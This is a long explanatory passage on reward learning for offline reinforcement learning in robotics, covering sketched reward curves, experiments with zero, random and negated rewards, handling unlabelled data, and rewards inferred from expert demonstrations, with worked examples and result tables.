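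Suppose the gripper is hovering over the green block in x₁, which the annotator drew at 0.3, and holding the block above the red one in x₂, drawn at 0.6. The gap of 0.3 is large enough for the pair to count. If the model predicts 0.50 and 0.55,

L_rank = max(0, 0.50 − 0.55 + 0.1) = 0.05

Training pushes the two predictions apart until they differ by 0.1, and then the loss is zero, even though the annotator drew a gap of 0.3. Sketched values of 0.5 and 0.8 would give the same loss. The scale still matters a little, because the pair would not count if the values were 0.3 and 0.4.

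Comparisons within episodes don't determine how one episode compares with another. A model could order every episode perfectly and still give the best moment of a failed attempt a higher reward than a finished stack elsewhere. A second loss sets a common standard:

L_success = max(0, 0.9 − r(x)) if s(x) > 0.85

L_success = max(0, r(x) − 0.7) if s(x) < 0.85

The model should predict a reward of at least 0.9 for frames that the annotator marked as successful and at most 0.7 for all others. The total loss is L_rank + 10 × L_success, so a prediction of 0.8 for a frame not marked as successful adds 10 × 0.1 = 1, twenty times as much as the ranking error in the example.

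The policy receives the predicted reward at every step, so it can still have the same problem as Popov and colleagues' robot. If holding the block earns 0.7 per step and a finished stack earns 0.9, a robot that often drops the block earns more by holding it than by trying to stack it. The trained policies did learn to let go, but the two losses don't guarantee this. Somebody still had to choose the thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9, although a designer can reuse them for other tasks.

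### Old recordings, new labels

The trained reward model scores every stored frame for the new task. An episode recorded while the robot was learning to lift can be reused as data for stacking, probably with low rewards, and labeled again for the next task. The states and actions stay the same, so the robot doesn't have to repeat the episode.

For policy training, a quarter of each batch comes from recordings of the target task and the rest from the whole store. The algorithm resembles D4PG, in which one network estimates Q-values and a second learns to choose actions with high estimates. The first network predicts a distribution of possible returns instead of a single average. The algorithm has neither pessimism nor a term that favours the recorded actions, so little protects it from overrating unrecorded ones.

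Cabi and colleagues tested the final policies on the robot under three conditions. The normal condition used familiar green blocks and large red objects near the centre of the basket. The hard condition used less familiar objects, with smaller red ones in varied places, and the third used green objects absent from training. They also retrained the policies without parts of the data or the method, keeping the reward model fixed when they changed the data. The table gives success rates in per cent.

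| Training | Lift, normal | Lift, hard | Lift, unseen | Stack, normal | Stack, hard | Stack, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| No random-motion recordings | 80 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Only recordings of the task itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Average return only | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

On the cloth task, the full system succeeded in 74% of 50 trials with random starting conditions.

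Each percentage in the table comes from ten starting positions, so a difference of 10 points is a single trial. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. Removing the random-motion recordings led to seven fewer successes over all 60 trials, which suggests that those recordings help, but the difference could be partly luck. Training only on the task's own recordings had a clear effect, reducing successes from 35 in 60 trials to 1.

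Recordings of other tasks matter a great deal, even though few of them show the goal, because they show what happens when the gripper misses, pushes an object away or closes on nothing. From these examples, the network can learn that such actions are worth little instead of having to extrapolate their value. Cabi and colleagues consider this diversity essential to their result, and note that in earlier studies standard algorithms failed when trained only on expert data or on the history of a single agent.

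This is a strong reason for anyone with a large archive of recordings to keep the failures and irrelevant episodes, if labeling them takes little work. But the task-only datasets were both smaller and less varied, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of variety. It also used only one algorithm, and a pessimistic one might have needed less of the other data.

The choice of algorithm also affects how much harm reward errors do. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020), by much of the same team, compared D4PG with critic-regularised regression (CRR). CRR imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with high estimated value, much as IQL does in its last step. On four tasks with a simulated arm, CRR did nearly as well with a learned reward as with the true one. D4PG reached reasonable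 scores on two of the tasks with the true reward, but failed completely with the learned one. Konyushkova and colleagues suggest that CRR is more robust because it trains its policy by something close to imitation and uses the rewards only to estimate values.

### Reward delusions

In the early rounds, the robot often did things that the reward model scored highly but nobody wanted. Cabi and colleagues call these errors "delusions" and attribute them to reward models that had not yet learned from a wide enough range of situations. For example, if every sketched episode with the gripper right above the red block ended in a stack, the model might give that position a high reward even when the gripper is empty.

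A delusion is an error in the reward labels, not an overestimate of an action's value as in Q-learning, so pessimism does not protect against it if the mislabelled frames are in the dataset.

To remove a delusion, the team ran the policy, watched for the unwanted behaviour, sketched some of the episodes that contained it, and retrained the reward model and then the policy. This usually took two or three rounds per task. In the stacking examples, the first round's policy picked up the green block and dropped it, the second round's tried to stack it, and the third round's succeeded. Better rewards were probably only part of the reason, because each policy also trained on more data than the last: about 82%, 94% and 100% of what the team eventually collected.

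Each policy therefore trained offline, but the whole procedure depended on live runs, so it can't be used to correct a sepsis reward. Reviewing the highest-scoring stored frames might expose some delusions without a live run, because the reward model labels only recorded frames during offline training. The team held back about a tenth of the sketched episodes for validation, but this kind of check can miss situations that nobody has sketched.

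For another task, inserting a USB key into a computer port, Cabi and colleagues updated the reward model and the policy together while the robot practised, instead of training offline. They started with 100 sketched demonstrations and no older recordings. Averaged over three repetitions, the policy's success rate passed 80% within eight hours, during which the annotator added about 65 sketches. Live practice can evidently make reward learning fast, but only where a failed attempt has minor consequences.

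### What sketching saved

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, give a rough idea of the labour involved. They timed 12 annotators labelling robot recordings in several ways. Giving numerical progress scores directly took 2.6 minutes per minute of video. At ten frames a second, that is about 230 frames per minute of work, which fits the "hundreds" that DeepMind reported for sketching. At that rate, sketching the 585 cloth episodes would take about eight hours, since they amount to roughly three hours of video if they were of average length. Sketching all 191 hours of soft-object recordings would take about 500 hours.

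The reward model saves most of that difference. With sketching, people also don't have to divide a task into stages, choose a reward amount for each stage or install instruments to track the objects. An annotator needs to understand the task, but not how a learning algorithm adds up rewards.

Every new task also needs its own demonstrations, sketches and reward model, and people have to set up objects, watch the robot and judge its attempts. Cabi and colleagues list human involvement during training as a limitation. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, still describe human labour as a central bottleneck in repeated rounds of robot training, because people have to evaluate failures, step in, reset scenes and collect new data each time. They respond by dividing the work between two specialists, who together supervise twelve robots.

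Fewer labelled episodes would probably be enough. In their simulated tasks, Konyushkova and colleagues replaced the drawn curve with a simple label for each frame, 1 if the task was complete and 0 if not. With these labels on only 16 to 47 successful episodes per task, the results came close to those with true rewards, as long as the reward model also trained on unlabelled episodes and treated every frame in them as a failure. With 200 to 300 demonstrations, frame labels were unnecessary. However, the labels came from the simulator's true reward, so they had none of the errors or disagreements of human annotators.

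Some tasks don't suit sketching, as Cabi and colleagues acknowledge. Walking, for example, has no final state to approach, and every stride brings the legs back to where they started, so there is no natural curve to draw. Their reward model also judges each moment with no memory of earlier ones, which would be a problem for a robot packing several identical objects. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that the first and second pick can look nearly the same even though they represent different amounts of progress.

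### Progress labels in later datasets

Later projects still estimate progress, but few ask people to draw it. Zhang and colleagues describe dense manual labelling as costly, subjective and hard to scale. The simplest substitute is elapsed time, which needs no annotator and gives a frame halfway through a successful video a progress value of 0.5. But people work at different speeds and pause in different places, so *SARM* (2025) notes that the same state, such as a fully flattened shirt, can receive values from 0.2 to 0.8. *SARM* instead has annotators mark the subtasks in each recording, then gives each subtask a share of the progress scale equal to its average share of the time.

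*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asks even less of annotators, who mark only whether the robot is progressing, regressing or standing still. In a study with five annotators, this produced 250 labelled samples per eight-hour shift, compared with 100 for marking subtask boundaries. A model trained on these labels then labels further recordings.

Cao and colleagues have annotators make both kinds of mark, showing where each subtask ends and which stretches went badly. A fixed rule then turns the marks into a full progress curve. Annotation took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 for direct scores, and reviewers accepted 90% of the annotations without revision, compared with 76% for direct scores. Reviewers accepted annotations that followed the instructions, so the higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the resulting rewards are more accurate.

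Later work has kept the ranking idea more than the drawing tool. For *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026), people and a vision-language model separately marked stalls, setbacks and recoveries in a collection that began with about 100,000 robot recordings. In a subset of 8,146 recordings, they agreed on the main category 88% of the time. When a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the training loss requires the frames after the drop to score lower, by a set margin, than those before it and those after the recovery, so nobody has to decide how much progress the robot lost.

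## Training on deliberately wrong or missing rewards

Sketching reward curves and tuning weights by hand is worthwhile only if the trained policy depends on the reward labels. A simple test is to deliberately corrupt the labels and retrain. On some of the most popular offline RL datasets, the resulting policy is hardly worse, and sometimes it is better.

### The D4RL datasets

D4RL includes mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand and traffic control, but its best-known tasks involve three simulated bodies that have to run forwards: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah". Each has five datasets. The random dataset records an untrained policy, the medium dataset a partly trained one, and the expert dataset a fully trained one. The medium-expert dataset mixes medium and expert recordings. The medium-replay dataset records the learner as it trained to medium skill, so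 it contains many different behaviours. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

The hopper's reward at each step is

r = 1 if it is still upright + forward speed − 0.001 × (squared torque)

A hopper episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends as soon as the hopper falls or tips too far. Walker episodes also end with a fall, while half-cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps.

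Researchers still test new offline methods on all three bodies. For example, *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (November 2026) tests a method that penalises unfamiliar actions.

### Zeros, random numbers and negated rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents for *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, many of them on wrong rewards. For these agents, they replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its negative. The negated hopper reward penalises the robot for staying upright and moving forwards.

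The table gives scores for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic offline algorithm.

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Hopper, expert | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| Walker, medium | 68 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 42 | 51 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
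| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

On the medium hopper data, ATAC did better with each of the three false rewards than with the true one. The recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average. ATAC's hopper stayed up for 808 steps with the true reward and for almost the full 1,000 with any of the false ones. But on the medium-expert half-cheetah data, false rewards halved the score, leaving it well below that of plain imitation.

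Other algorithms varied in how much the wrong rewards affected them. PSPI, which is also strongly pessimistic, behaved much like ATAC. IQL with zero rewards should reduce to behaviour cloning, and both scored 53 on the medium hopper data. CQL fell from 81 to 2 on the medium walker data when zeros replaced the true rewards. The decision transformer, which predicts recorded actions from a desired return and doesn't explicitly maximise anything, scored between 62 and 64 on the medium hopper data whichever reward labels it was trained on.

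Li and colleagues also tested 15 simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection. Each dataset held 10 scripted demonstrations and 100 noisy versions of them, and the tests used new goal positions. ATAC inserted a peg in 82% of attempts with the true reward and in 83% to 92% with false ones, compared with 58% for cloning. When the task was opening a drawer, though, zero rewards cut ATAC's success rate from 72% to 35%, and cloning beat both with 88%.

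The experimental setup gave the false labels some help. For most algorithms, the researchers tried up to four settings for each dataset and kind of label, and kept the one with the best true score. Someone who lacked a reward couldn't do that. The researchers also deleted the transitions in which the hopper or the walker falls, but only for the false labels. When they checked the effect of deleting the falls while keeping the true reward, ATAC scored 88 instead of 85 on the medium hopper data, so the deletion doesn't explain why false rewards did better there. IQL and CQL did clearly worse in this check, so some of their failures with false labels may come from the deletion rather than the labels.

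### How pessimism can stand in for a reward

The small example with states S, T and B shows how this can happen. Erasing its only reward left both actions at B with a value of 0, so nothing favoured the goal over the dead end. Now add pessimism, and suppose that the recording that enters the dead end simply breaks off there. The dataset doesn't contain what happens next. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the worst possible return is −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10, and a fully pessimistic algorithm assigns that value to the unknown. The goal is different, because the dataset marks it as a proper end, after which nothing more can be lost. With every reward set to zero:

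Q(B, to dead end) = 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9

Q(B, to goal) = 0

The policy goes to the goal. With negated rewards, entering the goal gives a reward of −1, so its Q-value is −1, which is far better than −9. The reward labels would have to be very wrong to outweigh the penalty for leaving the data.

Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

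maximise the return under the given labels, subject to never leaving the recorded states and actions

The constraint applies to all future steps because the recursion for Q-values passes the penalty back from the edge of the data to earlier states. The policy therefore avoids even a recorded action if it later leads outside the data, whereas behaviour cloning copies such actions. If every policy that satisfies the constraint also does the task well, the reward labels can only affect which good policy is chosen.

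This is also why the researchers deleted the falls from the data. If the data includes episodes that end in a fall, a hopper can fall over and still stay within the data, and rewards of zero at every step don't discourage it.

### The key and the lava

Pessimism works only if the recordings also favour good behaviour. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which touching a key gives a reward of 1 and touching lava gives −1. The recorded trajectories are far from optimal. Those that touched lava ended early, and those that reached neither ran until time was up. Those that reached the key count as the longest, because the agent could stay there forever.

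On the grid, a pessimistic algorithm called PEVI learned the same successful policy from all three kinds of false reward, while behaviour cloning failed. PEVI starts from low values and subtracts a penalty from each action's value in a state. The penalty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the dataset contains that action in that state, so an action with 100 recordings gets a tenth of the penalty of an action with one. PEVI also treats a trajectory that stops early as having the lowest possible return, so it favours long trajectories, and the longest ones end at the key.

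Length bias means that longer recordings tend to be better ones. The medium hopper data have a strong length bias because each recording stops when the hopper falls, and the score is almost proportional to the length. Meta-World's original episodes all last 500 steps, so they would not generally have this bias. It appears in Li and colleagues' datasets because they ended each episode at success, so a successful episode can be treated as endless, while a failed one is cut off after 500 steps.

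Expert recordings have a different kind of bias. If all the data come from the best policy, an agent can stay within the data only by doing what that policy did, so any reward labels work.

The general theorem has three conditions. The data must cover every state and action that the best policy would visit, though they needn't cover any others. The algorithm must be pessimistic enough, and the dataset must have a positive data bias, meaning that for any reward labels in some chosen set, every policy that solves the constrained problem also does nearly as well as possible under the true reward. Under these conditions, the learned policy comes close to the best possible true return and rarely leaves the data. The gap in return and the frequency of leaving the data both shrink towards zero with more data and more pessimism.

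Positive data bias comes close to assuming the conclusion. What the proof adds is that pessimism really does enforce the constraint, and whether the constraint is enough depends on the dataset. Li and colleagues estimate the bias by training on false labels and taking the worst true result:

estimated bias = best possible return / (best possible return − worst return with false labels)

With scores normalised so that 100 is the best, ATAC's results give a bias of 100 / (100 − 91.5) ≈ 12 for the medium hopper data and 100 / (100 − 41) ≈ 1.7 for the medium-expert half-cheetah data. The bias counts as infinite if the worst result is at least as good as the best possible return. The calculation requires true returns, so a hospital or robotics team without a reward can't use it to check whether they need one.

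The half-cheetah datasets have no length bias because all their episodes last equally long. In the medium-expert data, an agent can stay close to the recorded behavior and still score anywhere from about 0 to nearly 100, so it needs a correct reward to tell good behavior from bad. The medium-replay data for the hopper and walker pose a similar problem because they show many ways of staying upright.

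A dataset can also be biased against what its users want. Li and colleagues warn that pessimism then makes the policy keep unwanted behavior from the data, including social prejudices, and that new reward labels can't easily correct this. In hospital records, even length bias is ambiguous, because a short stay can end in recovery or death.

An offline algorithm's tendency to stay close to its data can be useful when people control what the data contain. Li and colleagues deleted every transition with a safety violation from 16 datasets of simulated robots, then ran ATAC on the rest with the ordinary reward. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine of them, compared with seven for the best specialised safe-learning method, chosen separately for each task. On the four tasks that involve circling, ATAC exceeded the limit by a factor of roughly three to six. Somebody also has to label the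 violations, though this is simpler than designing a dense reward.

### Zeros for unlabelled data

In practice, rewards are more often missing than negated. A team may have ten thousand transitions with reward labels and a million without. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tests a crude fix, giving every unlabelled transition the lowest possible reward, normally zero.

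Setting missing rewards to 0 distorts the rewards the algorithm learns from. If a share f of the recorded visits to a state and action carry the true reward r and the rest carry 0, the average reward is f × r. If f is the same everywhere, say 1%, every reward shrinks by the same factor and the best policy stays the same. If f varies, the ranking of actions can change. An action worth 1 with labels on 1% of its visits averages 0.01, while an action worth 0.2 with labels on 10% of its visits averages 0.02 and looks twice as good.

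In return, the algorithm gets far more evidence about what actions lead to. In Yu and colleagues' analysis, the error from having too little data grows with the square of the task's length, while the error from false zeros grows only linearly. Long tasks with a lot of unlabelled data should therefore benefit most.

Their hopper experiments used 10,000 labelled transitions and a million unlabelled ones. They also tried a filter that keeps an unlabelled transition only if its pessimistic Q-value is high compared with those of the labelled transitions.

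| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zeros | Zeros with filter | True labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77 | 79 | 82 | 86 |
| Expert | Medium | 77 | 65 | 78 | 65 |
| Medium | Random | 29 | 10 | 33 | 39 |
| Medium | Expert | 29 | 107 | 109 | 108 |
| Random | Expert | 10 | 96 | 101 | 103 |

False zero rewards did serious harm when mediocre labelled data was combined with random unlabelled data. True labels would have raised the score from 29 to 39, but zeros lowered it to 10. Adding medium data with zero rewards to expert data also lowered the score, to 65, but true labels gave the same result, so the extra recordings caused the drop, not their labels. In the last two rows, a million expert transitions carried the lowest possible reward, but the policy still reached expert level because it stayed close to the data, most of which came from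 an expert.

Setting missing rewards to zero can even work better than predicting them. In a medium-sized Ant Maze, training on 10,000 labelled expert transitions alone gave a score of 17. Adding the unlabelled data with zero rewards raised the score to 83, the same as adding it with true rewards. When Yu and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the missing rewards, the policy scored 0. They point out that a predictor overrates some transitions, which the policy then seeks out, while a false zero can only underrate a transition. However, their predictor had learned only from a small set of expert data, which is much less informative than the mixture of successes and failures for which Cabi and colleagues' annotators sketched rewards.

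Across ten tasks for a simulated robot arm working from camera images, adding filtered unlabelled data with every reward set to zero gave an average success rate of 75.0%. Adding filtered data with its true rewards gave 74.8%, and using the labelled data alone gave 60.8%. In a diagnostic check, about 60% of the unlabelled data succeeded at the task in question, so the zeros were not mostly correct by luck.

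### Choosing which rewards to label

A team that can label only some states with rewards has to choose which ones. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, studied this choice in six small worlds and four simplified Atari games. They started from datasets without rewards and limited how many states they could label. They filled in the missing rewards as Yu and colleagues had done, trained a policy with Q-learning and measured its true return.

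Some of the selection rules needed no outside feedback. One rule labelled the states that appeared most often in the data, and another picked states at random. A "guided" rule began with common states and gradually moved towards those that lead to the state with the highest estimated value. The guided rule usually did well when more states could be labelled, but none was best in every setting.

In a world of two rooms joined by a doorway, labelling half the states at random gave a return of 0.7 out of 1, while favouring common states gave 0.2. The doorway is very important, but few recordings pass through it. On a walk along a cliff edge, labelling 30% of the states at random gave a return of −1,275, compared with −93 for a rule that favoured states the current policy would visit. More labels didn't always help that rule, and its return fell from −73 with 70% of the states labelled to −97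 with 90%, possibly because every step on this walk loses a point, so any state left at zero looks better than it is.

The researchers then used an evaluator that reports the true return of any trained policy. Testing every selection is still impossible, since there are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 states out of 50. Instead, they added one state at a time, always choosing the one that raised the return most. This came close to the best selection, and the chosen states also worked on datasets collected by other policies. But such an evaluator requires running policies, perhaps hundreds of them, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

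The best selections have patterns that a person could use without an evaluator. They usually include the goal first, then other states along the best route. When actions have partly random results, they also include states just off the route, from which the agent can recover. They include traps early, even when the budget is small, because an unlabelled trap gets the same zero reward as unlabelled safe ground. For a robot, this suggests labelling successes, near misses and accidents before routine movement.

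### Controls for an automated reward

To show that an automated reward contributes something, researchers need to train the same algorithm on zero rewards, with the same amount of tuning. On the medium hopper data, ATAC scores 94 with zero rewards and 85 with the true reward, while cloning scores 53. If a new reward model labeled this data and ATAC then scored 90, the model would beat the true reward and cloning but not zero rewards.

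Behaviour cloning is also a useful control, because it shows whether reinforcement learning was worth using at all. In the drawer task, that depended on the algorithm. With the true reward, ATAC did worse than cloning, but IQL succeeded in 93% of attempts and the decision transformer in all of them. *SR-Reward* (2025) replaces D4RL's rewards with learned ones and compares the results with those from the true rewards and from cloning. Only a zero-reward run can separate the effect of the reward labels from that of pessimism.

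The gap in score between training on the true reward and training on zeros also shows whether a dataset can test a reward model. For ATAC on the medium-expert half-cheetah data, the gap is 45 points, which is large enough to distinguish a good reward model from a bad one. On the medium hopper data there is no gap.

Researchers who learn rewards from preference labels, which are judgements of which of two recorded segments is better, encountered this problem before Li and colleagues explained it. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an early version of *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), described a test that replaced each reward in D4RL with zero or with the dataset's average. On the medium half-cheetah data, the average reward gave a return of 3,984, compared with 4,096 for the true one. In a medium-sized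 maze, where the recorded agent moves between random points, the true reward gave a score of 135, and neither constant gave one above 35.

They kept only 5 of 17 datasets for their main comparison because uninformative rewards caused a loss of about 20% or more on those five by their measure. Some of the results behind that choice are not strong evidence. On the expert half-cheetah data, for example, training with a constant reward gave a slightly higher return (511) than training with the true reward (468). The same algorithm reached a return of 4,096 when trained on the medium data, so it had evidently learned little from the expert data with either reward.

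Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, noted that most papers in their field still relied on D4RL, and built new datasets from the training histories of Meta-World agents. On one button-pressing task, IQL succeeded 88% of the time with the true reward and 10% with a standard reward model trained on 500 preference labels. More elaborate earlier methods rarely improved on that model across the new datasets. Choi and colleagues' method, which sorts recordings into ranked lists instead of comparing unrelated pairs, reached 67% on the same task. These differences would be hard to see on data where all-zero rewards work well. Li and colleagues' false labels had often worked on Meta-World too, but with recordings of near-expert behaviour that ended when the agent succeeded.

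### Varied recordings need correct rewards

Reward labels still matter, especially when the data are varied. False labels do the least harm when the recordings cover a narrow range of behavior and are mostly good, but in that case imitation often does nearly as well as offline reinforcement learning. Offline reinforcement learning is more useful with varied data because it can combine parts of many attempts, but the policy then also has more ways to do the wrong thing while staying within the data. Li and colleagues conclude that without a good reward, adding diverse data can make the policy worse. Cabi and colleagues' robot needed a varied archive to learn at all, but it also had a reward model that scored every frame for the task.

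The same recordings can be used to train policies for several tasks only if the rewards change with the task. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random attempts at controlling a cart with a pole hinged to it, each 200 steps long. They then labelled the recordings with learned rewards for three tasks. The policy trained to balance the pole kept it up for 111 steps on average, compared with 23 in the recordings. The policy trained to swing the pole clockwise did so for 128 steps, compared with 71, and the one trained to swing it anticlockwise did so for 190, compared with 72. If the learned rewards had been replaced with zeros, all three training runs would have had identical data.

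## Rewards inferred from a few expert demonstrations

If a dataset is too varied for zero rewards to work, somebody has to specify which behaviour is good. For many tasks, demonstrating good behaviour is easier than describing it in a formula. An expert performs the task once or a few times, and a program compares every other recording with these demonstrations. The closer a recorded step is to what the expert did, the higher its reward. This produces dense rewards without anyone having to divide the task into stages.

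Cloning one demonstration would rarely work, because the demonstration doesn't show how to recover from a mistake. The rest of the dataset contains many situations that follow a mistake, and once this data has reward labels, an offline method can learn from it how to get back to what the expert did.

### Matching a recording to a demonstration

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, introduced optimal transport reward labelling (OTR). Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. OTR spreads a total weight of 1 evenly over the states of a recorded trajectory, and another weight of 1 evenly over the states of the demonstration. It then finds the cheapest way to match the two. If c is the distance between two states and μ is the weight that the cheapest plan moves between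 them, the reward for a recorded state s is

r(s) = − sum over expert states e of c(s, e) × μ(s, e)

Suppose the expert's positions are 0 and 1 and the recorded positions are 0 and 3. Each position has a weight of ½, and the cost is the distance.

| Matching | Cost of recorded position 0 | Cost of recorded position 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with 0, 3 with 1 | ½ × 0 = 0 | ½ × 2 = 1 | 1 |
| 0 with 1, 3 with 0 | ½ × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 3 = 1.5 | 2 |

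Splitting the weights between the two matchings gives a total between 1 and 2, so the first matching has the lowest total. The rewards are therefore 0 for the first recorded step and −1 for the second.

The equal weights stop a recording from scoring well by staying where the expert started. A recording with positions 0 and 0 never leaves a place the expert visited, but half of its weight must still go to the expert's position 1, for a weighted distance of 0.5. But the matching ignores the order of the steps, so a recording that visited 3 before 0 would get the same two labels. Robot states usually include velocities, which partly makes up for this.

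On D4RL, Luo and colleagues measured distance by the angle between two state vectors and used a fast approximate solver. They also passed the rewards through an exponential function. For the Ant Maze tasks, this function was 5 × exp(T × r), where r is the original reward and T is the episode length. With T = 2, the rewards of 0 and −1 in the example become 5 and 0.68. Labelling a million transitions took about a minute, compared with 20 minutes to train IQL on them.

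### Results with one demonstration

To test OTR, Luo and colleagues deleted the rewards from D4RL datasets, used OTR to label the recordings with new rewards, and trained IQL on the result. With one demonstration, OTR scored a total of 685.5 points on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 692.4 for the true rewards and 466.7 for behaviour cloning. With ten demonstrations, it scored 694.3. The table groups the scores by simulated body, with three datasets for each.

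| Training | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 134 | 124 | 209 | 467 |
| Cloning the best tenth | 176 | 244 | 247 | 666 |
| IQL, OTR rewards | 174 | 257 | 255 | 686 |
| IQL, true rewards | 178 | 252 | 262 | 692 |

The first row also serves as a zero-reward control, because IQL with zero rewards becomes behaviour cloning. OTR's labels have one advantage over zeros that is unrelated to the expert, because the exponential makes every label positive and a hopper that stays up longer therefore collects more reward. But half-cheetah episodes all last equally long, and OTR still recovered 40 of the 44 points between cloning and the true rewards on them. Most of that gain came from the medium-expert dataset, where the main task is to distinguish the expert recordings from the mediocre ones.

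Luo and colleagues used the true reward once, to choose the recording with the highest return as their demonstration, and they describe this as a convenience for testing. Cloning the best tenth of the recordings, which relies much more on the true returns, scored only slightly lower than OTR.

OTR also did about as well as the true rewards in the Ant Mazes (384 points against 378) and on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand (122 against 118). The Adroit result means little, because nearly all the points came from twirling a pen. On opening a door, hammering a nail and moving a ball, neither set of rewards led to a score above 6 out of 100.

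### Classifiers, prediction errors and visit counts

ORIL, which Żołna and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from unlabelled ones and uses the classifier's output as the reward. Because some unlabelled steps may be as good as the expert's, ORIL trains the classifier with a method designed for data in which only positive examples have labels. In Luo and colleagues' version of the experiment, ORIL scored 588.5 with one demonstration and 618.3 with ten. It did about as well as training on the true rewards on the half-cheetah, but scored 30 on the medium-expert hopper data, where plain cloning scored 53.

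Chaudhary and Behera (2025), in *From Novelty to Imitation*, report a total of only 433.6 for ORIL on the same nine datasets. On the medium-expert walker data, ORIL scores 111 points in one paper and 12 in the other. Differences this large suggest that implementation details can matter more than the choice of method, and that a baseline's score in a competitor's paper deserves some caution.

Chaudhary and Behera's own method, ReLOAD, uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, so its output for any pair of successive states is arbitrary but fixed. The second learns to reproduce those outputs, and trains only on the expert's transitions. On similar transitions it predicts the first network's output well, and on unfamiliar ones it usually doesn't. The reward is the squared prediction error, made negative:

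r(s, s′) = −‖fixed output − predicted output‖²

ReLOAD needs no matching and no record of the expert's actions, and adds less than a minute to training. With one demonstration, it scored 733.2 on the locomotion datasets, about 41 points more than training with the true rewards. Part of that lead may come from tuning. In the last step of IQL, the parameter β controls how strongly the policy favours high-value actions. ReLOAD's settings include β = 6 for this step, whereas the score for the true rewards comes from β = 3.

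The theory behind ReLOAD is weaker than its results. Chaudhary and Behera try to prove that the average prediction error is higher over the whole dataset than over the expert's transitions. They assume that some group of unfamiliar transitions has a high error, then treat the average over all unfamiliar transitions as at least that high. This doesn't follow, since the other unfamiliar transitions could have errors near zero.

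*SR-Reward* gives high rewards to what the expert does often. It learns a successor representation, a vector M that adds up the features φ of the current state and action and of those that follow, with later ones discounted:

M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γM(s′, a′)

This is the recursion for Q-values with features in place of the reward. The length of M is the reward for the step. A neural network may return a large value for states it has never seen, so the method also adds noise to the expert's states and actions and trains the network to give these noisy copies lower rewards, depending on their distance from the originals. This guards against wrongly large rewards only near the demonstrations.

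OTR and ReLOAD use one demonstration to label a large mixed dataset, whereas *SR-Reward* assumes that the whole dataset consists of good demonstrations. Its test of dataset size used 10 to 500 demonstrations. With an offline algorithm called SparseQL, the learned reward scored 117 on the hammering task and 74 on the walker, compared with 71 and 84 for the true reward. These comparisons are weak evidence of the reward's quality, because wrong labels do the least harm when the data comes from experts, and cloning scored 114 on the hammering task without using a reward. The results on three harder tasks, whose datasets contain no rewards, are more interesting. The learned reward scored 71 for stacking cubes and 52 for turning a tap, compared with 51 and 20 for cloning. For each training run, though, the researchers tested the policy in the simulator every 10,000 steps and kept the best version,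 which a team without a simulator couldn't do.

### Good behaviour that looks different

All these methods measure quality by resemblance to the expert. Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object in *PROF* that a task may have several good solutions, only some of which look like the demonstration.

For example, suppose an expert passes above an obstacle, through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), where (2, 0) is the goal. One recording passes below the obstacle and reaches the goal. Another follows the expert's route but stops halfway. With ordinary distance as the cost and a weight of ⅓ per step, OTR's raw rewards add up as follows.

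| Recording | Positions | Reaches the goal | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes below | (0, 0), (1, −1), (2, 0) | Yes | −0.67 |
| Stops halfway | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 1) | No | −0.47 |

The failed attempt gets the higher return. A second demonstration, passing below the obstacle, would fix this, because OTR compares each recording with every demonstration separately and uses the best match. But somebody then has to think of and demonstrate every acceptable route.

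A distance between states also doesn't reflect which parts of the state matter. If the state of a robot like Popov and colleagues' brick stacker listed nine joint positions and three coordinates for the brick, a recording in which the arm moved exactly like the expert's but missed the brick would match on nine of the twelve numbers. A designer could give the brick's position more weight, but that takes the kind of task knowledge demonstrations were supposed to replace. Chaudhary and Behera note that OTR's distance measure often needs tuning for each environment.

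The benchmarks rarely expose these problems. There is little variety in how a good hopper hops, and imitating the best recording works well.

### Reward code written by language models

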